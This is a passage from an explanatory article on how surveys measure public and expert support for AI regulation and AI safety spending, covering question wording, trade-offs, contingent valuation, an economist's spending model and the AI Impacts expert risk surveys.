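| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards | Ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% | 21% |
| Ban on more powerful systems | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Local data centre with AI guardrails | No local data centre | 47% | 38% |
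| No local data centre | Local data centre without AI rules | 57% | 21% |

The first three rows form a consistent order, with standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. A single percentage for a ban means little, because from these rows a campaign for a ban could truthfully report 63% support and its opponents 21%. AIPI described the ban to respondents as lasting only until research proved the systems safe.

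AIPI says it paired most options with their strongest objection, but its description of the questions gives some reason to doubt this. The option with standards mentioned preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons, while the option without regulation placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. An opponent of regulation would probably have mentioned new medicines or competition with China instead. The 78% is therefore weak evidence about how standards would fare against a good opposing campaign.

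The report also overstates one result on data centres. It says that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a local data centre with guardrails, but only 47% of all voters chose one when they could refuse it. The party figures fit a different question, which didn't let voters refuse both options. In that question, 73% preferred a data centre with guardrails to one without rules. AIPI's most quoted figure, the 86% who want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, comes from an agree-or-disagree statement with no stated cost, so people's tendency to agree with statements may have raised it.

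AIPI's voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. When Fox News asked a similar question about who should oversee AI, almost the same share (61%) chose some part of government, with 26% choosing state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while 28% chose the technology industry. Fox News called voters "divided", but much of the disagreement is evidently about which part of government should be in charge. Gallup let people choose more than one answer, and they chose the government (54%) and companies working together (53%) about equally often. Many people therefore don't see the two as alternatives.

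### Safety rules and competition with China

Many people who want caution on AI also want their country to lead in it. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, so at least 59% held both views (80 + 79 – 100). In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81% put safety ahead of leading in innovation and 69% thought it important to keep competing with China, so at least half held both views. CBS News also reports that most Americans want to slow AI down and also think the country must develop it faster than China.

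Competition looks less important when people rate it alongside other goals. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer than half gave it to competing with countries like China. Gallup's 79% presumably includes people who think a lead is only somewhat important, so the two polls don't contradict each other.

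People can consistently want both safety and a lead. They may believe that careful development produces better technology, or that other countries could agree to the same limits. In Gallup's survey, 42% wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and 14% wanted the United States to work alone. Others may not have noticed the conflict, because the pollster asked about the two goals separately. Fox News came closest to making people choose, and about 80% chose caution, but a voter could pick "careful" development without believing that it would put China ahead. A harder question would state that the rules would allow China to overtake the United States and ask whether people still wanted them.

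### Varying the cost

A researcher can vary the stated cost instead of naming only one. In a scenario experiment, respondents read different versions of a situation, and the researcher compares their answers. A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. Respondents usually choose between two packages with randomly selected features, and repeat this for several pairs.

Suppose proposed AI laws differ in whether they require safety tests and whether they delay new medicines by two years. This invented table shows how often respondents choose each combination.

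| | No delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | 72% | 58% |
| No safety tests | 42% | 28% |

Tests raise a law's average share from 35% to 65%, or 30 points. The delay lowers it from 57% to 43%, or 14 points. People therefore dislike the delay but would accept it to get the tests. A question about tests alone would measure their popularity but not how long a delay people would tolerate. Because the computer assigns the features at random, differences between respondents could explain the effects only by chance.

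Social Europe (2026) describes a survey of 24,493 people in the United States, South Korea and nine European countries. Researchers asked how strictly governments should regulate AI that replaces workers if the job losses brought firms no extra profit, if they brought higher profits, and if new jobs appeared as well. Social Europe dates the fieldwork to spring 2024 in its summary and to 2024–2025 in its text, but either way the results predate the debates of 2026.

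Support for strict rules was highest when firms gained nothing, lower when profits rose, and lowest when new jobs were expected. The stated effect on jobs mattered at least as much as political ideology, which was the strongest predictor among respondents' own characteristics. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the prospect of new jobs reduced demand for regulation across the political spectrum. With new jobs, the predicted preference fell below "moderate" regulation for every group except the left, which stayed close to "moderate".

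The scenarios varied AI's effect on the economy rather than the cost of regulation, so they test a slightly different point from the "even if" questions. But they do show that demand for strict rules can change a lot with those effects. A government could expect less support for restricting AI at work if it expected AI to create many jobs, and more if it expected AI to eliminate many. Social Europe doesn't report whether each person saw one scenario at random or answered all three. If they answered all three, they may have noticed what the researchers were varying and exaggerated the contrast.

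Average demand for strict regulation was also lower in Denmark and Norway than in Britain and the United States. Social Europe suggests that people accept looser rules where unemployment insurance is more generous. But the comparison covers only 11 countries, and many other differences between them could explain the pattern.

### Are there any trends?

None of the trade-off questions above has an earlier result to compare with. Similar questions from different pollsters can't be combined into a valid trend, as three polls from 2023 show. In January, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. In April, Rethink Priorities put nearly the same question to 2,444 adults. In July, YouGov, polling for AIPI, asked 1,001 voters about a federal agency to regulate AI.

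| Poll, 2023 | In favour | Against | Neither | In favour, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January | 55% | 41% | 4% | 57% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | 70% | 21% | 9% | 77% |
| AIPI and YouGov, July | 56% | 14% | 30% | 80% |

Read as a trend, the polls show support rising by 15 points in three months and then losing nearly all of that gain in the next three. Among people who took a side, support rose in both periods. The two results differ mainly because the share of people who gave no clear answer changed between polls.

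The 15-point gap between Monmouth and Rethink Priorities is too large to be sampling error, and some of it could be a real reaction to the warnings of that spring. But the polls differed even more on AI in general, with 9% of Monmouth's respondents expecting it to do more good than harm, compared with 48% of Rethink Priorities'. Opinion can't plausibly have improved that much during months of warnings. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have frightened people, and Rethink Priorities recruited on Prolific, whose members may be unusually comfortable with technology. Either difference could also have affected answers to the question about an agency.

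Quinnipiac University (2026) repeated the same question on regulation and found that the share of Americans who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. If both polls were about the same size, the margin of error on the change is a little over 4 points, so the rise is probably real, though it barely exceeds that margin. The question states no cost. It also measures relative preference, meaning whether people want more or less of a policy than they now get. The answers could therefore change because the government acted, even if nobody's ideal amount of regulation changed.

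Doubts about the government's competence have been steadier. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, roughly unchanged since 2023. In the same poll, 6 in 10 said the use of AI was moving too quickly. AP-NORC found a similar 64%, but it asked all adults about AI's development, while Fox asked registered voters about its use.

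A panel would be a good place to repeat a trade-off question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 people in February and March and reinterviewed 1,241 of them in June and July. With retention that high, researchers could see which people stopped supporting a rule after, say, news that China had taken the lead.

### How much does AI weigh in a vote?

A legislator can safely ignore an 86% majority if hardly anyone votes on the issue. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, measures of how much AI mattered to voters varied widely, mostly because some questions required respondents to sacrifice more than others did.

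In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), AI came eleventh among 16 issues that registered voters rated by importance, just behind gun policy. After the vote, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported on exit polls, which interviewed people as they voted and in the weeks before. The survey company SSRS ran exit polls for a group of television networks and the Associated Press, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 describes an October CNN poll on registered voters' single top concern.

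| Question | AI | Other issues |
|---|---|---|
| Very important to your vote (Pew, October) | 44% | Economy 84%, healthcare 68%, gun policy 45% |
| A major factor in your vote (exit polls, November) | AI data centres: over half | Cost of living: nearly 90%, counting "crucial" and "major" |
| One of your top two issues (the poll Jain describes, May–June) | 6% | – |
| Your top concern (CNN, October) | 10% at most | Corruption 19%, democracy 18% |

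A voter can call ten issues "very important" but has only one top concern, so the first two rows show how many people care about AI, and the last two show how many might put it ahead of something else. The lower figures are more useful for predicting votes. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that in the Associated Press's survey of about 80,000 voters, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue facing the country.

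The exit-poll figure is also about data centres, which people oppose for reasons that have little to do with AI safety. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) is by researchers who surveyed 1,000 adults in August and found that 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

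Lawmakers are under strong pressure over where companies build data centres. Pew found that 61% of voters dislike leaders who support building them nearby, and 43% dislike this a lot. Talking Points Memo reported that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit construction. It concluded that Democrats now have an electoral incentive to regulate AI, because opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates even after accounting for party and ideology. But many Democrats campaigned against data centres, so some of their supporters may have adopted the candidates' position rather than chosen the candidates for it.

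Voter pressure for rules on frontier AI is weaker and less tested. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters in a Quinnipiac poll would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails. But the question covers only that position, while real candidates also have a party and a view on prices. Probably far fewer than three-quarters of voters would cross party lines over AI, and a conjoint experiment with candidates instead of laws could show how many.

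Lawmakers sometimes act without that pressure. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. State attorneys general, legislators and 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium, and they may have influenced the vote more than voters did.

In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, thinks whichever party convinces people that it has the right approach could benefit. The benefit may be larger among Democrats, since 54% of voters who back Democratic candidates told Pew that AI was very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who back Republicans.

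## How can surveys measure support for spending on AI safety?

Most respondents in Gallup's survey supported rules that slow AI development, but many people would welcome slower development and so give up little by supporting such rules. Spending is a harder test, because money for AI safety has to come from taxes, other programmes or the rest of a company's budget. Researchers can ask about it in four main ways, which the table illustrates with invented questions.

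| Method | Model question |
|---|---|
| Too little, about right or too much | Is the country spending too little, too much or about the right amount on preventing harm from AI? |
| Dividing a fixed budget | Of every $100 that an AI company spends on research, how much should go to making its systems more capable, and how much to making them safer? |
| Contingent valuation | A national programme to test AI systems would cost your household $50 a year in extra tax. Would you vote for it or against it? |
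| Choice experiment | Here are two AI safety programmes, with what each would do and what it would cost your household. Which would you choose, or would you choose neither? |

### Too little, about right or too much

The General Social Survey (GSS), run by the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, has asked Americans about national spending in this way since 1973. Interviewers explain that the country faces many problems, none of which has an easy or cheap solution, and then name the problems one at a time. *Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018* (Smith and Son, 2019) summarises the answers with a net score, the percentage who say "too little" minus the percentage who say "too much".

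The format is good for tracking because people can answer in seconds and the same three options fit any programme. Its main weakness is that a programme's name can affect answers more than its purpose does. Since 1984 the GSS has run experiments that use different names for some problems, which Smith (2006) describes in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*. These are the 2018 results for three pairs of names.

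| Name in the question | Too little | Too much | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance to the poor | 73.2% | 7.2% | +66.0 |
| Welfare | 23.6% | 38.9% | –15.3 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | 54.7% | 11.1% | +43.6 |
| Assistance to big cities | 21.7% | 33.8% | –12.1 |
| Halting the rising crime rate | 69.3% | 6.8% | +62.5 |
| Law enforcement | 54.0% | 10.7% | +43.3 |

In *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, Smith compared surveys by several pollsters from 1968 to 1985 and found that support for more spending averaged 39 points higher for "the poor" than for "welfare". A politician who saw only the "welfare" results might cut help for the poor and expect voters to approve.

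Smith found that racial attitudes predicted answers about "the poor" just as well as answers about "welfare". This rules out the popular explanation that the difference arose because Americans associated welfare with racial minorities. However, people who thought their taxes were too high tended to oppose spending on welfare, but not spending on the poor. Smith concluded that "welfare" also makes people think of waste and bureaucracy.

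Questions about AI could easily have the same problem. "Preventing AI disasters" implies success, while "grants for AI safety research" describes a programme that might fail. Smith and Son think that implying success raised the scores for solving cities' problems and halting crime. A tracker should therefore test two names for the spending, so that readers can see how much the results depend on the name.

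The format also lets people ask for more of everything. In 2018, 53% of Americans said their own federal income tax was too high, yet more people wanted to raise spending than to cut it in about four-fifths of the areas in the survey. A majority for more AI safety spending would therefore be weaker evidence of support than it seems. Support for spending also rises and falls in many areas together. Between 2014 and 2018, the net score for scientific research rose by 7.7 points, but the average for all 23 areas rose by 18.6 points, so the increase is not good evidence of growing enthusiasm for science in particular. Without questions about other programmes, researchers tracking support for AI safety spending could mistake a general shift in attitudes to spending for a change in opinion about AI.

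### The thermostat model

A fall in the share of people who want more spending doesn't have to mean that they care less. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops when the room warms up. In his model,

relative preference = preferred level – actual level

People who say the government spends "too little" on AI safety are comparing current spending with the amount they want, so their answers depend on both. If spending rose from $1 billion a year in the first wave of a survey to $4 billion in the second, for example, fewer people might say "too little" even if the amount they wanted had not changed.

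| Share of people | Preferred spending, wave 1 | Answer in wave 1 | Preferred spending, wave 2 | Answer in wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1 billion | About right | $1.5 billion | Too much |
| 40% | $2 billion | Too little | $3 billion | Too much |
| 40% | $6 billion | Too little | $9 billion | Too little |

Suppose everyone wants 50% more spending in the second wave than in the first, so the average preferred level rises from $3.4 billion to $5.1 billion. Actual spending rises even faster, so the share who say spending is "too little" drops from 80% to 40%. Journalists would probably report that support for AI safety spending had halved.

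The GSS results on defence show a similar pattern. The share of Americans who thought the country spent too little on defence fell from 61% in 1980 to 31% in 1982 and 16% in 1985, while the government was expanding the military. The preferred level of spending can also change quickly. The same share had doubled between 1978 and 1980. Defence spending had not collapsed in those two years, so people must have wanted more than before.

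People can also react before any money is spent. The share who thought the country spent too little on health fell from 76% in 2008 to 60% in 2010. Smith and Son link the drop to the Affordable Care Act, which Congress passed in March 2010 to expand health insurance. Most of the new spending came years later, so people were probably reacting to news of the law or to the political fight over it. Their answers depend on how much they think the country spends, which may be far from the true amount.

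A tracker for AI safety should report actual spending next to the opinion figures. Company spending is difficult to report because the leading AI developers had not publicly disclosed how much they spend on safety, according to a release by the non-profit Just Capital (2025). Without those figures, if more people said that companies spend too little, researchers could not tell whether the public wanted more safety work or companies had cut it.

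### Dividing a fixed budget

Asking people to divide a fixed sum makes the trade-off explicit, because every dollar they give to safety is unavailable for other uses. For example, a pollster can ask them to divide $100 of public money among AI safety, cybersecurity and preparing for pandemics, or to divide a company's research budget between making AI more capable and making it safer.

When a survey asks people to divide a budget among categories, the results depend heavily on which categories it lists. People without a firm view are likely to split the money evenly, which gives safety 50% if the categories are capability and safety, but only 20% if the pollster divides capability into language, images, robotics and speed. The boundary between capability and safety can also be unclear. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it more useful and, in some ways, safer, and few respondents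 could say which part of the budget should pay for that.

Safety's share of a budget can grow even if spending on safety doesn't. Suppose a company spends $90 on capability for every $10 on safety, and a respondent wants it to halve its capability work and leave safety alone. They would choose $45 and $10, which raises safety's share from 10% to 18%. Many Americans want AI to develop more slowly, so a pollster should ask how large the whole budget ought to be before asking people to divide it.

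### Voting on a price

In contingent valuation, respondents vote on an imaginary programme at a stated price, which the researcher chooses at random for each person. The method uses a vote because people are familiar with voting yes or no. Asking them to name the most they would pay would be simpler, but hardly anyone has experience of buying a reduction in risk from AI.

Suppose 70% of people would vote for an AI safety programme at $10 a year per household, 50% at $50, 35% at $100 and 20% at $200. Then 20% of people (70% minus 50%) would pay $10 but not $50. To be cautious, the researcher counts them as willing to pay only $10, and likewise counts the other groups at the highest of these prices they would accept.

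| Would pay | Would not pay | Share of people | Counted as | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | $10 | 30% | $0 | $0.00 |
| $10 | $50 | 20% | $10 | $2.00 |
| $50 | $100 | 15% | $50 | $7.50 |
| $100 | $200 | 15% | $100 | $15.00 |
| $200 | – | 20% | $200 | $40.00 |
| | | 100% | | $64.50 |

The average is at least $64.50 per household. With about 130 million American households, that comes to roughly $8.4 billion a year.

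More than half of the average comes from the 20% who accepted the highest price. If the researcher had also asked about $400 and 10% had said yes, the lower bound would have been $84.50. A tracking survey therefore has to use the same prices in every wave. The median, $50 in this example, is less sensitive to the highest price. It is also closer to what a legislator needs to know, because it is the price at which the programme would tie in a referendum.

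The method needs a large sample because only part of the sample is asked about each price. With 1,000 people divided equally among the four prices and a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error on the $64.50 estimate is about $7.70. The margin of error on a change between two such waves is about $11, so a rise from $64.50 to $74 could be due to chance.

A more serious problem is hypothetical bias, where people promise more in a survey than they would pay, since saying yes costs nothing and feels generous. Researchers can reduce the bias by naming a compulsory payment such as a tax, reminding people what else they could buy with the money, and counting only those who are sure of their answer. The bias can also distort a trend, because people may think harder about the price once Congress is debating a real programme.

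People are also often insensitive to the size of the risk reduction. Suppose half the sample votes on a programme that would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone from 2% to 1%, and the other half on one that would lower it from 2% to 1.9%. The first programme prevents ten times as many expected deaths, so it should be worth far more. If both halves would pay about $60 on average, they are expressing approval of a good cause rather than valuing a particular reduction in risk. Taken literally, a single payment of $60 from a household of two would imply a value per life of $3,000 in the first case and $30,000 in the second. Researchers should always vary the size of the reduction, because this problem can't be detected in a survey that describes only one.

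### Choosing between packages

A choice experiment is a conjoint experiment in which cost is one of the features that vary. For example, one package might offer independent testing of AI systems by a government agency for $150 a year in tax, and another might offer research grants to universities for $50.

The researcher can use people's choices to put a price on each feature. If an extra $100 of tax lowers the share who choose a package by 20 points, and independent testing raises it by 12 points, testing is worth about $60 a year to the average respondent (12/20 × $100). For designing a programme, this is more useful than a single vote because it shows which parts people would pay for.

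The weakness is that people comparing several features at once may ignore some of them. If many ignored the cost, so that the extra $100 lowered the share by only 10 points, the same calculation would give testing a value of $120. That is twice the earlier value, even though respondents wanted testing no more than before.

Researchers have used choice experiments to study AI regulation, but apparently not yet to estimate how much people would pay for AI safety. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, varied the purpose of regulation, who would carry it out and how strict it would be, but not its cost.

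### What have pollsters asked about AI safety spending?

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a series of surveys that repeats the same question about money for AI safety with comparable samples of the public. Just Capital's quarterly survey comes closest. For Just Capital's *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025), the Harris Poll asked 2,052 American adults in October 2025 what percentage of companies' total AI investment should go to AI safety.

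Newsio's *AI's potential excites executives and investors but general public remains skeptical* (2025) reports that about half of the public and 60% of investors said companies should spend more than 5% on AI safety. Corporate leaders were more likely to say they planned to spend between 1 and 5%. The groups may differ less than these results suggest, because the public and investors were asked what companies should do, while corporate leaders were asked what they plan to do. The investor sample was also only 98 people who had registered for a single conference, and some of them were analysts.

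"More than 5%" could mean 6% or 60%, so the result doesn't show how much people want companies to spend. Few respondents had probably thought about the percentage before, and they may have taken the answer options as a hint about what is normal. More of them might have chosen a high figure if the options had gone up to 50%. Just Capital added in its October release that 5% would be hundreds of billions of dollars. But even $200 billion is 5% of $4 trillion, which is far more than companies were investing in AI in a year.

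Just Capital also asked separately how much companies should spend on workers who lose their jobs to AI. In January 2026, close to 60% of the public again said more than 5%, according to *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026). When each cause has its own question, people can support high spending on all of them. Another Just Capital question comes closer to a fixed budget by asking how companies should divide their profits from AI. The public wanted to spread the money among lower prices, support for workers, and safety and security, while investors wanted most of it to go to shareholders.

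Even where Just Capital repeats a question, its first two waves can't show how opinion changed among all adults. The first wave covered all adults, but the second left out people who don't use or care about AI, about 28% of the population. Between the waves, the share who expected AI to be good for society rose from 58% to 66%. If 37% of the people left out also expected this, the share among all adults would still have been 58%. Just Capital notes the change in a footnote and warns readers about it, but calls the difference a "directional" shift in sentiment. That overstates the evidence, because opinion may not have changed at all.

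The reports also describe the question about displaced workers differently. The first gives the base as total AI investment and the second excludes infrastructure, so 5% may have been a much smaller sum the second time. Corporate leaders' answers do seem to have changed. Just Capital (2026) found that the share willing to spend more than 5% on displaced workers rose from 9% in autumn 2025 to 17% in summer 2026. But the first wave included only 111 corporate leaders, and if the third included about 100, the margin of error on this 8-point change is about 9 points.

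Polls about public money are rarer still. In January 2025, AIPI (2025) asked voters whether Congress should authorise the government's AI Safety Institute by law, and 56% said yes, 12% said no and 32% weren't sure. Another question described a bill that would also pay for testing facilities and prizes, but didn't give its cost. By contrast, Data for Progress' *A Strong Majority of Voters Believe Congress Shouldn't Fund AI Innovation* reports a poll that asked about spending nearly $32 billion of taxpayers' money on AI research and development. Three in five voters opposed it, including 54% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans.

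Many voters may have opposed the $32 billion because it was for developing AI rather than making it safe, so their opposition doesn't show that support for safety spending disappears once people hear the price. A split-ballot experiment could test this by asking some respondents about spending on AI development and others about spending on AI safety, with half of each group told the same dollar amount and half told none.

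In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center used the GSS format to ask whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Asking the same question about spending on AI safety would add a few seconds to each interview. Some surveys of experts have asked questions that were no more precise. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that a strong majority of machine-learning researchers said safety research should be a priority, but this doesn't show how much they think should be spent on it.

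### How much would be worth spending?

Economists can estimate, without asking the public, how much it would be worth spending on AI safety. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, does this for the United States in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025). He is not the Jones who runs the daily survey of support for AI.

In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. More spending means a lower chance of extinction, but less to live on in the meantime. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

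s / (1 – s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, and average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, so the person should spend about 1.8% of income on reducing the risk.

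This is only a rough calculation, because effectiveness and risk depend on how much people spend. Charles Jones therefore also solved a fuller version 10 million times, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from ranges he considered reasonable. In the main version, the risk without any spending was between 0 and 2%, and spending could remove anywhere from none to all of it.

| Version of the model | Best to spend nothing | Best to spend at least 1% of GDP a year | Average best share of GDP |
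|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 33.1% of runs | 65.1% of runs | 8.1% |
| Some concern for future generations | 15.0% | 84.2% | 18.4% |
| Risk of up to 10% | 12.8% | 86.5% | 20.7% |

Spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in about two-thirds of the runs, even if people care only about themselves. The percentages depend on the ranges assumed, and nobody has good evidence on how much risk a given sum would remove, so two-thirds is not the probability that such spending is justified. In a third of the main runs the best amount was zero, generally because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

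Charles Jones compares spending on AI safety with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The comparison shows that people sometimes accept large costs to avoid death, but governments imposed part of the loss, so the 4% doesn't only reflect what people chose to pay. Jones also acknowledges that it may not have been the right amount.

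His model and a poll measure different things, so his result can't be right or wrong about public opinion. He chooses values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life, then calculates what a consistent person who accepted those numbers should do. Survey respondents say what they would support based on their own beliefs. Someone who opposes any spending might disagree with him only about the risk. If the chance of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1%, and his other baseline values stay the same, the best amount to spend is zero.

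The amounts are also very different. At his figure of $85,000 for GDP per person, 1% of GDP is $850 a year per American, or about $290 billion in total. A contingent valuation survey that offered no price above $200 per household could not give an average that high, however worried people were. Just Capital's 5% is also a smaller amount. If companies invested $500 billion in AI in a year, 5% of it would be $25 billion, less than 0.1% of GDP.

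A survey could link the two approaches by asking people to estimate the risk, and how much a programme would reduce it, before they vote on whether to pay a given price for the programme. If people who put the chance of extinction at 20% would pay no more than people who put it at 1%, they may doubt that the programme would work, or may not have taken the numbers seriously. If they would pay much more, beliefs about the risk would explain part of the difference between public opinion and the economist's answer. Legislators need both kinds of evidence because a programme that is worth its cost can still be voted down.

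### Can people answer without knowing what is spent now?

Most people don't know how much governments or companies spend on AI safety, and they can be badly wrong even about programmes that politicians have argued over for decades. PBS's *Where U.S. adults think the government is spending too much* cites surveys in which Americans estimated, on average, that foreign aid makes up 31% of the federal budget, when the true figure is 1% or less.

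Suppose someone believes that foreign aid takes up 31% of the budget and thinks 10% would be reasonable. They will say the country spends too much on foreign aid, although they want at least ten times what it actually spends. The answer is sincere and follows from the belief, but a legislator who cut foreign aid because of it would be doing the opposite of what the person wants. Answers about AI safety spending could mislead legislators in the same way, but they would still be a fair measure of whether people feel the problem gets enough attention.

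The obvious remedy is to tell respondents the current figure, but the way a pollster presents it can steer them. A budget of $100 million sounds large, but the same budget sounds too small when described as about 30 cents per American, or less than 0.002% of federal spending. Using adjectives is worse, because the pollster is then telling people what to think of the number. One question in AIPI's January 2025 poll described the government's standards institute as "strapped for federal funding", which gives anyone who accepts that description a reason to support more money.

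A pollster can measure how much a spending figure steers answers by giving one third of the sample no figure, one third the figure in dollars and one third the same figure as a share of the budget. If the two informed groups give similar answers and the uninformed group differs, the information probably corrected a mistake. If the two informed groups differ, the way the figure is presented is affecting their answers. In a tracker, the figure has to change whenever spending does, so it would be sensible to include in every wave an uninformed group whose question wording never changes.

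Contingent valuation depends less on this knowledge, because people vote on what a new programme would add and what it would cost them. They still need to believe that the programme doesn't duplicate something that already exists.

Companies often don't publish how much they spend on safety, so a pollster could ask about an imaginary figure: "Suppose an AI company spent 5% of its research budget on safety. Would that be too little, too much or about right?" The pollster would show each person 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% at random. If 60% of people said that 5% was too little and 40% said the same of 10%, the typical person would want between 5% and 10%. Some people would take the stated percentage as a hint about what is normal, as they may have done with Just Capital's options. But if the pollster used the same percentages every year, changes in the answers would not depend on how much companies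 had actually spent.

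## What do repeated surveys of experts and officials add?

AI researchers are more likely than the public to know what AI systems can do and how much work goes into making them safe, and elected officials can turn a preference into a rule. Repeated surveys of either group are rare, and surveys of experts are harder to run well than surveys of the public.

### Who counts as an AI expert?

Pollsters can sample American adults by drawing postal addresses at random and checking the result against the census, but there is no census of AI experts. Researchers usually write to people who have published papers at leading conferences. This method is easy to repeat but misses anyone who builds AI systems without publishing. The problem is probably getting worse. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that leading AI companies publish less and less at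 the conferences where the main expert survey recruits, so the survey probably includes too few of their researchers.

Evidence on what those researchers think often comes from volunteers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and another at 10% or more. But the non-profit that made the videos found interviewees through its own contacts, and those who agreed mostly had views they wanted to share.

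Most experts don't answer surveys. Vael Gates, who interviewed AI researchers while at Stanford University, recalls that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied, and that those who did were more likely to be friendly, sociable people with time to spare.

The field's membership also changes quickly. Many researchers who published in 2024 were probably still students in 2016, so a change in the average opinion could come from new people entering the field rather than anyone changing their mind.

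### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a repeated cross-section that the research project AI Impacts has run four times. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says that almost all of that year's questions were identical to those in the two earlier waves. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each wave.

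| Wave | Respondents | Median chance of an outcome like human extinction | Want AI safety research prioritised more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 69% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 70% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% |

AI Impacts invited authors from two publication venues for the first two waves and has invited authors from six since 2023. According to its *FAQ*, it writes to every author whose contact details it can find, sends reminders and pays people who complete the survey. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. For the latest wave it wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed nearly a quarter of the replies because they came from people it had invited by mistake. The results came out only in September 2026, and the answers predate all of that year's events.

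The apparent doubling of the risk estimate between 2023 and 2024 may not reflect a broad change in opinion. People tend to estimate such risks in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their answers. Both years' figures come from a question about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 2016 figure, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), is for "extremely bad" long-run effects, with extinction as an example.

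The share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more is a better guide. In 2023 it was between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In 2024 it was 51% across three versions of the question, according to Portfolio. Concern may therefore have risen by as much as 13 points or hardly at all.

The falling response rate could also have produced some of the rise. Suppose that 15 of every 100 researchers answer in one wave, and 6 of those 15 (40%) put the risk at 10% or more. If one of those six and four of the other nine don't answer the next wave, the share rises to 5 out of 10 (50%), although nobody has changed their mind.

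### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Critics suspect that the risk estimates are high because people who worry about AI are more willing to take part. AI Impacts replies that its invitations don't mention risk, and the 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction.

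Specialists in AI safety are unlikely to have produced the headline figure of 5% in 2023. The best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate. However, uninterested researchers who answered could still differ from those who didn't.

AI Impacts also compared the response rates of different groups. Women were about a third less likely to take part than researchers in general, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to take part, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate would have reduced the overall figure. These checks cover only the 2023 wave, and the lower response rate in 2024 is a reason to repeat them.

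Another objection is that researchers who build AI have no special ability to predict its effects on the world. AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts may be unreliable, but argues that they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The forecasts are good evidence of that worry, but much weaker evidence that the true risk is near 10%.

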